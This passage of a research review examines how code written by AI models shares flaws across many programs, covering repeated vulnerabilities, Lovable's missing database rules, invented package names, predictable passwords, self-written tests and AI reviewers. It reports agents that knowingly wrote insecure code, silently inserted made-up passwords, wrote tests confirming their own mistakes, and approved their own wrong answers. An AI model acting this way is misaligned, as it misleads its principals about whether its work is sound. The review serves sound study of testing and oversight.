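Kordonsky and colleagues also measured repetition without making predictions. They counted each combination of a feature and a finding once per type of application. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of these combinations appeared in more than one application of the same type, and 42% to 59% appeared in at least one other type.

They conclude from this gap that the model tends to produce many of the flaws whatever the application is for. The gap is weak evidence, because a combination can reappear in four other types but only one of its own, which gives it more chances elsewhere even if the type makes no difference. Still, it is striking that about half of the combinations reappeared in other types at all.

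The researchers also gave the models each task in five wordings. Only 12% to 36% of the combinations for a task appeared under more than one wording, so most kinds of mistake did not recur. This is a reason not to assume that every defect in the wholesaler's invoice program is also in the other 99 programs.

All these figures count scanner findings, which are not proven ways to attack an application. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns. The rest were false alarms, which can look like a repeated flaw because a scanner that flags a harmless piece of code will flag it every time the model writes it. Kordonsky and colleagues point out that both scanners showed consistent patterns, so errors in one tool are unlikely to explain the whole result.

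The scanners also detect only the weaknesses on their lists. Neither would flag a refund program that wrongly counts 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. The study shows that models repeat some security mistakes across unrelated programs, but it does not measure how often they repeat mistakes about business rules.

### Habits of one model and habits of many

To find out how much of a profile is specific to its model, Kordonsky and colleagues tested profiles on applications written by other models. They measured coverage, the share of an application's findings that a profile predicts. Using another model's profile lowered coverage under Semgrep by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36, which implies a fall from about 62% to 46%.

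Another model's profile was therefore about three-quarters as good as the right one. Some of that 46% is luck, since random guesses were also right at least once in a fifth of the applications. Most of it probably comes from mistakes the models share, and the 16 points lost come from habits of the particular model. Grok's habits seem the most distinctive, since using the wrong profile lowered the share of its applications with at least one correct prediction by 25.7 points, compared with about 14 for Composer and Claude.

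Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, also found a large overlap between different models' most common security weaknesses. They gave eight models 1,071 Python tasks covering 21 types of weakness, and listed the ten types that occurred most often in each model's code. The eight lists together contained only 11 types. Eight random lists of ten would almost certainly have included nearly all 21.

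Part of this overlap may come from the test itself. The test had more tasks for some weaknesses than for others, and CodeQL may detect some more easily, which would push the same types to the top of every list. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Two programs can also have the same type of weakness without failing on the same input, because each type is a broad category.

More recently, Deng and colleagues tested whether individual flaws recur. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an AI agent to add the same feature again. The original applications had been built with Claude Code or Lovable, but the repeats used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With a short, ordinary prompt and the middle-sized model, the same or a similar flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs (about 26%). Quirks of the original tools can't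 easily explain these repeated flaws.

They ran each task three times under each of eight settings, for a total of 1,680 runs, and the flaw came back in 434. If every run had the same 26% chance, about 57% of the groups of three runs with the same task and setting would have had mixed results, but only 22% did. The published totals also imply that when one run brought the flaw back, another run in its group did so 72% of the time. So the flaw usually came back in all three runs or in none, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict if some tasks are much harder than others for the generator.

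The settings changed how often the flaws returned:

| Change from the ordinary setting | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 11% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 12% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Stronger model | 26% |
| Weaker model | 40% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 46% |

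Deng and colleagues think the detailed prompt did badly because the agent followed it too literally and left out protections the prompt didn't mention. A company that reuses one prompt for 100 programs can therefore raise or lower the number of flaws in all of them at once. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since in 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent had noted the risk and produced the insecure code anyway.

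### Missing access rules in applications built with Lovable

Lovable is a platform where an AI agent builds applications from people's descriptions. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival platform Replit, noticed that a site built with Lovable would give anyone the data of all its users. The pages of such a site query a database directly, and a set of rules known as row-level security determines which records each visitor may read or change. This site was missing those rules.

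Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that they found 303 poorly protected database connections in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The true number was probably higher, because they scanned only home pages and didn't log in. But showcase projects may not be typical, and some of the data may have been meant to be public.

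Testing each application separately would probably have missed the problem. A site with missing access rules still works for legitimate users, so an owner who tested it would see the right records on the right pages. The flaw appears when a stranger sends a request, and the same script could send one to every site. Palmer's scan was finished the day after the first discovery.

In a technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer traces the flaw to a failure to enforce secure default settings. The notice gives the example of Supabase, a database service that turns protection on by default for tables created in its dashboard but not for tables created with written commands. An AI agent would presumably use written commands, so its tables would be unprotected unless it also turned the protection on.

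Lovable disputes that this is a flaw in its product. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's database of security flaws, records the company's objection that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The dispute was still unresolved when INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same flaw, was updated in April 2026. That entry rates the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

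The objection is partly fair, because only the customer knows who should see which records. But it is about who should have prevented the flaw, and many applications had the same flaw regardless of who was responsible. Preventing it would also be hard for customers who may have chosen Lovable because they can't program. In April 2025 Lovable added a security check, but according to Palmer, it only tested whether any access rules existed, not whether they were correct.

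In 2026, a different problem, a weakness in Lovable's own systems, exposed the source code and database passwords of customers' projects. The Next Web reports that the company fixed the weakness for new projects, but that existing ones were still exposed 48 days after a researcher reported it. The wholesaler could face the same situation if its generator improved after October, because the 100 programs already in use would stay as they were.

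### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code downloaded by name from a public registry. AI models sometimes invent these names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) and checked the package names in their answers against the main Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist at the time. An earlier study found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024, so DeepSeek, the open model in this group, now does about as well as the commercial models, which have improved only a little.

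The models often invented the same names:

| Invented names | Number of names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

The 104 names in the first row are about 5% of all the invented names, but they account for 42% of the mentions. Each model answered each question only once, so most of a model's repeats must come from different questions. (Earlier versions of the study reported 127 such names, partly because they had counted some correct code as invented.)

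Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies produce the same wrong package name. Tutorials often use a package's informal name, and the companies train their models on much of the same public text. Models may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

An invented package is usually easy to catch because the computer can't find it, so the installation fails before the program can be tested. But somebody could register the name and upload malicious code under it. Every program that depends on that package would then install the malicious code, whatever the program is for.

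So far this seems to be rare. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. Churilov's list of the 104 names was public by mistake for most of that time, but people registered its names no more often than the others. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

These answers date from April 2026, so newer models' rates may differ. Small models that run on a user's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a checking tool flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models, and about half of those flagged, or roughly 11% of all the names, were missing from the registry.

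### Circuits, mechanical parts and molecules

All of this evidence concerns software, and most of it concerns web applications. It is unclear whether anyone has measured joint failure in circuits, mechanical parts or molecules designed by AI models. The percentages for web applications can't be used to estimate it, because they depend on what the models learned from public code and on which mistakes code scanners can detect.

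The causes of repetition could still apply. Suppose the wholesaler asks one model to design 40 plastic parts for greenhouses, including shelf brackets, hose hooks and window catches. For each part, the model looks up the plastic's strength at room temperature, although a greenhouse in June can be much hotter. All 40 parts hold during a trial in October. On the first hot day of summer, the shelves sag and the catches give way in every greenhouse that uses them.

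To measure this, researchers could take many parts one model designed for different purposes, put them under the same stress, such as heat or vibration, and record which ones failed together. For circuits, the stress might be a drop in the supply voltage. Computer simulation would make such tests cheaper, but it would miss the flaw if it repeated the designer's mistake. For example, if it also used the plastic's room-temperature strength, all 40 parts would pass again.

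## Designing trials that can reveal a shared flaw

A flaw that many programs share can be easier to find than a flaw in just one, but only if the trials differ and somebody looks at all the results together.

### Pooling results from different tests

The circle mistake in the missile-interceptor programs causes failures on 419 inputs in a million. A screening test of 200 random cases exposes it in a given program with probability

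1 − (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

Suppose 18 programs contain this mistake. If each program gets a different 200 cases, the programs cover 3,600 cases in total, and the chance that at least one fails is 78%. If they all get the same 200 cases, they all pass or all fail, so the chance stays at 8%, the same as for one program. Both plans take the same amount of computer time.

By the 3/*n* rule, testing needs about 7,200 different cases for a 95% chance of exposing the mistake. Eighteen programs can split these cases, running 400 each, instead of one program running them all.

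To benefit from the pooled result, the company also has to find out why a program failed and then try the same case on the rest. On average, only one or two of the 18 programs fail any of their own 200 cases, so a company that just discards those keeps 16 or 17 others with the same mistake.

The wholesaler's programs do different jobs, so somebody has to adapt a case that fails in one program to test the others. If the invoice program misreads a credit in parentheses, the stock program should be tested on a delivery note with a returned quantity in parentheses. One person also needs to see the failures from all 100 trials. If each employee reports a problem and gets a corrected program, nobody will notice that 30 of them reported the same problem.

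### Using clean trials to judge the generator

Trials that find nothing can also be evidence about the generator. Suppose the wholesaler starts with a 10% suspicion that the generator puts a certain flaw into every program it writes. If it does, each trial has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, independently of the other trials. This is a two-level model, in which the flaw is either in the whole set or absent from it, and chance then decides what each trial finds. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the generator has the flaw is

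0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9)

The chance that the flaw exists and every trial misses it is 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that there is no flaw is 0.9. One clean trial lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.5%. Fifty clean trials lower it to about 0.8%, because a flawed generator would pass all 50 only 7.7% of the time.

If 50 programs came from unrelated authors, each would have its own 10% chance of such a flaw. A clean trial would then be evidence only about the program tested, so each program would still have a 9.5% chance of being flawed, and nearly five of the 50 would be flawed on average. With one generator, the average is 0.4. The same trials are far more informative when the flaw is shared, but there is still a 0.8% chance that all 50 programs are flawed.

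The result depends heavily on the trials:

| Assumption | Chance of the flaw after 50 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Each trial has its own 5% chance of exposing the flaw | 0.8% |
| The same, but a flawed generator puts the flaw into only 30% of its programs | 5.0% |
| All trials run under the same conditions, which have a 5% chance of including the trigger | 9.5% |
| The trials cannot include the trigger | 10% |

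The wholesaler's October trials are somewhere between the first row and the last, and the company may not know where. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the trials could not have included the trigger, 50 clean trials lower the 10% only to 5.6%. More trials of the same kind could never lower the figure below about 5.3%, so the company should try something different.

The 5% is also a guess, but the company could check it by putting a known mistake into copies of 40 programs, running the usual trials, and counting how many of the mistakes the employees notice.

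### Comparing artifacts with one another

Some flaws become visible only when artifacts are compared. In *Vibe Password Generation*, a study from early 2026, the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. Common strength meters rated one of the passwords as excellent, with about 100 bits of entropy, meaning an attacker would need around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. But the model gave that password in 18 of the 50 conversations, and there were only 30 different passwords in total.

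Irregular used how often each character appeared in each position to estimate the passwords' real strength at about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random password of the same length. An ordinary computer can make the roughly 134 million guesses this represents in seconds. An attacker who knew the model's most common password would be right on the first guess more than a third of the time.

Suppose each of the wholesaler's programs protects a database with a password that the model made up. Every password would pass a strength check. But if each program has a 36% chance of getting the model's most common password, there is a 92% chance that at least two programs in a sample of just ten will share it. Randomly generated passwords would almost never match.

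Looking only for exact matches would miss many similarities. Irregular also ran the test on GPT-5.2 and published the first password from each of its 50 responses. Only one password appears twice, but 18 of the 50 begin with the same eight characters. Gemini 3 Flash's passwords showed similar patterns. Even at the highest temperature allowed, Claude produced its most common password in two of ten attempts.

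Coding agents sometimes add such passwords while setting up a database, without the developer's request or knowledge. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) points out that autonomous agents will also create accounts. An agent can easily avoid the flaw by calling a proper random number generator instead of inventing a password. Comparing the finished programs is a good way to check whether it did.

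Cryptographers had already found similar flaws in RSA keys, which protect much of the internet's traffic. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only if those primes are hard to recover. In 2012, a team led by Nadia Heninger and another led by Arjen Lenstra each collected millions of public keys and found that some shared a prime. If two keys were 143 and 187, for example, their greatest common divisor would be 11, and dividing by it would factor them into 11 × 13 and 11 × 17. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so factoring one alone is infeasible, but finding the greatest common divisor of two takes a fraction of a second.

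Heninger's team scanned servers that used TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and could work out the private keys of about 0.5% of them. Many were routers, firewalls and similar devices that had created their keys before gathering enough randomness. Testing one such key by itself would normally have found nothing wrong.

In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University reported a flaw in the RSA keys made by a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library chose primes of a special form, which made the keys much easier to break. The researchers found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys, but could then identify an affected key by examining that key alone. Official security certification of the chips had not caught it. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

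Besides passwords, the wholesaler can compare every outside service, software package, time limit and scheduled start time in the 100 programs. A simple search can find most of these. Suppose 60 of the programs start their nightly work at midnight because the model tends to choose that time. Each runs smoothly in its own trial, but together they may overload the database.

### Choosing inputs, dates and loads

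Testing each program on different inputs is most useful when nobody knows what triggers the flaw. The wholesaler might list 300 awkward inputs, such as amounts in parentheses, empty files and names with apostrophes, and give each program a random 30. If 30 programs share a flaw that one item on the list triggers, the chance that at least one program gets that item is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If every program gets the same random 30 items, the chance is 10%. It makes sense to devote a large share of the testing to awkward inputs because the failures of programs by one model are even more alike on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

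Once an item has made one program fail, the company should test every program on it. It should do the same with triggers it can name in advance. For example, 31 days picked at random from a four-year calendar have only a 2% chance of including 29 February, so it is better to choose that day deliberately and run all 100 programs on it.

The programs should also run together, on a copy of the company's systems. The trial could cover a leap day, the end of the financial year, a spring morning with ten times the usual orders, and an hour when the payment service is down. Only running the programs together will show whether 60 of them starting at midnight is too many. Imitations of outside services, like those StrongDM built, help because testers can't change the clock on a real bank's systems.

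Testers can tell that a program has crashed or rejected every delivery without knowing the right answers. A wrong price is harder to spot, so an employee should also work out some answers by hand, ideally one who did not write the prompts or discuss the task with the model. Working directly from the company's returns policy, that person might choose a plant ordered on 1 March, delivered on 12 March and returned on 5 April. The customer returned it 35 days after ordering but 24 days after delivery, so the result shows whether a program counts "within 30 days" from the order or from the delivery.

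A model update makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Irregular found that in the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 usually made up passwords itself, while Opus 4.6 usually called a random number generator. But Opus 4.6 went back to making up passwords when the request said "suggest" instead of "generate". A flaw that seems fixed in a new version may therefore return after a small change in the prompt.

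In the two-level model, suppose an update has a 20% chance of resetting the risk to the original 10%. The chance of a flaw in new programs then rises from 0.8% to 2.7%. The company should repeat the tests that matter most before it uses the updated model's programs, including any that replace programs that passed earlier.

### Tests by the model that wrote the program

It is tempting to have the model write the tests too. But the tests can repeat the program's mistake.

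Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs from three sets of programming tasks and left out programs with easily found mistakes. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, the tests found about 14% of the faults. When the model wrote tests in a fresh conversation, from only the task description, the tests found 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap.

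The number of tests was a poor guide to their quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests under one of these checking methods, but they found fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the task description alone. Nearly all the test suites also ran more than 90% of the lines in the programs, but a test can run a faulty line and still expect the wrong answer from it.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. When models saw faulty code, 3.84% of their tests endorsed the fault and only 2.98% exposed it. Konstantinou and colleagues' figure of 25% is better but still leaves three-quarters of the faults undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people still have to check the expected results in AI-written tests.

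Stronger models make the same kind of mistake on harder problems. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave coding agents 17 engineering tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends under a load. They examined 249 runs in which an agent tested and submitted a program that was wrong. In 73% of these failures the tests covered too few situations, and in 70% the agent relied on checks too general to show that the numbers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes.

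In 28.5% of the failures, the tests shared a mistake with the program. Kimi K3 misunderstood a property of a material and used the same misunderstanding to work out the expected results. Other AI models sorted the failures into categories and often disagreed, so the percentages are approximate. They also cover only failures, so they do not measure how often self-testing works.

*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a related problem "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to check other agents' solutions and sometimes added conditions that were not in the task. In eight of the 16 checking programs it examined, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that already met the extra condition, so more tests of that kind would not have revealed the mistake.

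Hamdi and colleagues also had different models do the coding and testing. The tester received the task and a runnable copy of the program, but not its source code, and the coder could not submit without the tester's approval. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct, compared with 70 when Astra wrote them in one attempt without running any code. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, compared with 74 for Fable alone.

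This evidence for using a second model is weaker than it looks, because both pairs could run and revise their programs, which Astra and Fable could not do alone, and nobody tried two copies of one model in the two roles. But writing the tests separately from the code takes little extra work, and the results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that even the same model writes better tests when it has not seen the program.

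### AI reviewers with the author's blind spots

A company that cannot read its programs could also ask an AI model to review them. How much this adds depends on whether the reviewer catches what the author missed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate.

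To measure similarity, they compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure also takes into account how confident the models are.)

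Among 130 models, the more accurate ones tended to be more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. This would make better reviewers less likely to solve the problem. However, the expected agreement accounts only for accuracy, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies, and a baseline that also included each question's difficulty might remove some of the similarity. Goel and colleagues did find that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason.

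*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a reviewer's gain as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before review. Suppose 90% of the wholesaler's programs are correct and a reviewer approves 95% of those. If it also approves half of the incorrect ones, 94.5% of the approved programs are correct, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the programs and approves 90% of the incorrect ones, the gain is only 0.5 points.

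In a study of 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that reviewers from a different family of models gave the largest gains, and models reviewing themselves gave the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that the newest models had already checked their work while solving the problem, so another check by the same model added little.

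A fresh conversation does not necessarily help. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. Even without knowing whose answers they were judging, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. Narrow questions about a visible detail worked better than asking whether the whole answer was right. For the refund program, a narrow question would be "Which date do the 30 days start from?"

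The results for programs are more mixed. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running the code. The reviewer could rewrite anything it judged incorrect.

| Author | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
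| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work, so a model doesn't always miss its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Having a different model review a program can therefore do more harm than good if the reviewer is weaker than the author and is allowed to change the program. It is safer to have the reviewer report a suspected mistake with an input that would demonstrate it, so that somebody can run the program on that input and check.

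In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Because the errors were planted, the trial also cannot show whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

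Some evidence suggests that top models have different blind spots. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other agents' coding work, their sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. However, two models that were each wrong 10% of the time would have an overlap of about 5% if their errors were independent. So the reviewers may differ a good deal and still share more mistakes than chance would predict.

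More reviewers can also help. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but it accepts that an agent may miss the weaknesses its own model tends to create, and recommends several reviewers based on different models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If reviewers of programs also tend to miss omissions, they may overlook the kind of flaw that makes many programs fail on a leap day.

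### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, while a trial covers only some. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then a person or an AI model constructs a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker, usually a much smaller program that experts can examine closely, checks every step. It rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so the author's blind spots do not matter at this stage.

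*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes such a system for vehicle software. It checks code against contracts, which state what each part of a program may assume and what it must guarantee. The system checks code the same way whether engineers or AI models wrote it, and the researchers tried it on modules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o.

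Trying to prove a program correct can reveal a trigger that nobody thought of. Suppose the specification for the wholesaler's contract program requires a valid renewal date for every valid starting date. The program that adds one to the year fails this requirement when a contract starts on February 29, because the next year has no such date. Any attempt to prove the program correct will fail on that case, even if the people who wrote the specification forgot about leap days.

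But a proof cannot correct the specification. If the specification for refunds counts the 30 days from the order date, a program that does the same will pass, and customers whose plants arrived late will lose their refunds. One model might write this rule into the specifications for the refund program, the letters to customers and the stock forecast, and all three programs would then contain the same mistake despite having valid proofs.

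Still, a specification is often much shorter than the program, so people have less to check. The wholesaler could define the return period once and make all three specifications refer to that definition. An employee would then have to check only one line, and could try it on the plant ordered on 1 March. If the line were wrong, all three programs would be wrong, but the company would know where to correct them.

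A proof also covers only the properties included in the specification. If the specification leaves out speed, the proof cannot rule out a failure when 60 programs start at midnight. The *Vero* test showed that AI models cannot always write both a program and its proof.

### How aviation qualifies its code generators

Makers of aircraft software have long used conventional code generators, which translate a precise diagram or model into code by fixed rules. A mistake in one rule can therefore affect every program that depends on it. In aviation, a company can address this risk by assuring the tool itself.

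DO-178C is the main guidance for civil aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers tools. Both date from December 2011. *AC 20-115C* (2013), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the rules. The FAA's newer circular, *AC 20-115D* (2017), follows the European guidance as closely as practical.

A company must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool to meet one of DO-178C's objectives and does not verify the tool's output, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this kind of software. The work required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a software failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects. TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest:

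| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company has dropped other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such reduction | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

By this logic, an AI model that writes programs belongs in the top row. An AI reviewer belongs in the middle row if the company stops other checks because of it. The principle could also apply outside aviation. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, explains that DO-330 is not tied to any one industry and that each industry can set its own criteria for the five levels.

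The strictest levels would be very hard for an AI model to reach. The developers of a conventional generator can state what code it should produce for each permitted diagram, and they can trace every rule in the tool to a requirement. Nobody has such a list of requirements for everything people might ask a model in ordinary language, and nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights as rules and check them one by one. A model may also produce different programs for the same request on different days.

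The usual way to avoid having to qualify the generator is to verify its output. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) does part of this by checking AI-written C++ against coding standards of the kind that DO-178C requires. These checks catch risky constructions, but not a misread returns policy. A proof checker can do more, and it is much easier to qualify than the model because it is small and follows fixed rules.

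Other parts of the approach suit AI models quite well. A company can qualify a tool for one limited use, keep a particular version of it, and repeat the work when something changes. The wholesaler could do this on a small scale before it asks for its 100 programs. It could have the model write 50 practice programs for similar tasks, each with a hidden trap such as a leap day or a credit in parentheses, and run them all on inputs that trigger the traps. If none of the 50 failed, the 3/*n* rule would put the generator's failure rate on tasks and traps like these below 6%. The wholesaler should use the same model version and prompts for the real programs, and repeat the exercise if either changes.

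## Choosing between one generator and several

A generator can pass 50 practice tasks and still have a flaw that none of them would reveal. The wholesaler could depend on it less by also using a second generator. Engineers call this design diversity, which means deliberately varying the authors, methods or tools to make joint failure rarer.

### Checking each other or sharing out the work

A company can have a second generator write another version of a program it already has, then compare the results of the two versions. If two refund programs give different results for the same return, an employee can review it before the customer gets any money.

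The second generator can also take over some of the 100 jobs. This changes how many programs fail at once, though it doesn't prevent failures by itself. Suppose each generator has a 1% chance each morning that some event triggers a flaw in all its programs. The table compares one generator with four that write 25 programs each. In the last column, half of each generator's risk comes from flaws that all four share.

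| | One generator | Four, with unrelated flaws | Four, with half the risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least 25 fail | 1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss, if it grows with the square of the failures | $10,000 | $2,575 | about $6,300 |

Using four generators instead of one makes it much rarer for all the programs to fail on the same morning, but more common for at least one to fail. The increase matters if the programs depend on one another. Suppose every order passes through a program that accepts it, one that reserves the stock, one that plans the delivery and one that sends the invoice. Orders stop on 1% of mornings if one generator wrote all four programs, and on 3.9% if four unrelated generators wrote one each.

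So it makes sense to use one generator for programs that can't work without each other, and different generators for programs that back each other up, like the two frost alarms. This assumes that the generators are equally good. If the second one is worse, splitting the work between them also raises the average number of failures.

### What can differ between two versions

Running the same program twice protects only against faults in the hardware. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units to track its motion, both running the same software. On its first flight, in 1996, the rocket was lost after a number grew too large for the space reserved for it and the active unit shut down. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp note that the backup had shut down just before, for the same reason.

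Two versions can differ in several ways, and each leaves something in common:

| What differs | Mistakes it may catch | Mistakes that usually remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample from the same model | Slips that the model makes only sometimes | The model's habits |
| The prompt | Misreadings caused by one wording | Most of the model's habits |
| The programming language or compiler | Overflowing numbers, compiler faults | Misread rules, wrong formulas |
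| The model | Habits of one model | Mistakes that are common in public code |
| A human author | Oversights typical of models | Gaps in the specification |
| The physical principle | Nearly any programming mistake | A wrong idea of what the system is for |

The options near the top cost almost nothing, so they are worth trying, but they change the least. Programs from different models had less correlated failures than programs from one model, and pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one often did better still. Changing the prompt hardly helped, though it is more useful if the old prompt may contain the mistake.

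The human-written version doesn't have to be new. The wholesaler could keep its old invoicing package and compare its totals with the AI-written program's. For the greenhouse, a device that works on a different physical principle might be a mechanical thermostat that rings a bell and contains no software.

### How alike different models are

Many companies would probably add a second model, which is cheap and easy to arrange. It helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

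Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten choices per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

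In the first set, using models from different companies made surprisingly little difference. After adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on only 2.2 percentage points more of their joint errors than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on 13.5 points more. In the second set, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a basic architecture added another 7.6.

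Two brands may even be selling the same model. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related. A customer who bought both for diversity would in effect have had one model.

Random picking is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when two models do give the same wrong answer, someone who relies on their agreement gets it wrong too, whatever the reason they agree.

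The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each pair of models had errors that correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlations. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

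However, this measure gives high correlations almost automatically, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters ignore the questions and give random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation of their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

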